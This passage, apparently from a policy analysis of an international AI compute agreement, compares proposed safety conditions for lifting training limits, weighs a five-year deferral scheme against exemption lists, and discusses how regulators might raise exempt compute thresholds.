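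Progress in safety gets the highest grade for accuracy, but there is no agreed definition of how much is enough. Finke discusses mathematical proofs that a system is safe, resistance to determined misuse, and a complete account of the concepts a model uses internally, but doesn't recommend any of them as a condition. Scher and colleagues suggest a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls against misuse.

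Finke therefore proposes postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions. If the countries couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Governments wouldn't have to commit to criteria that experts can't yet write. But a country that wanted no limit could refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. Expiry has the opposite effect on an exemption list, because the work then needs a licence again. Unless restrictions on research slowed progress, a limit fixed for five years would also in effect grow 243-fold at g = 3 and 100,000-fold at g = 10.

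Conditions this demanding make sense for the largest models, whose abilities nobody has seen before. A regulator that wants to raise an exempt limit from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP has an easier task, because laboratories will already have trained models of that size under licence and the regulator can test them directly. It doesn't have to wait for a general solution to alignment, but it must allow for the more capable models that laboratories will be able to train with 10^23 FLOP by the next revision.
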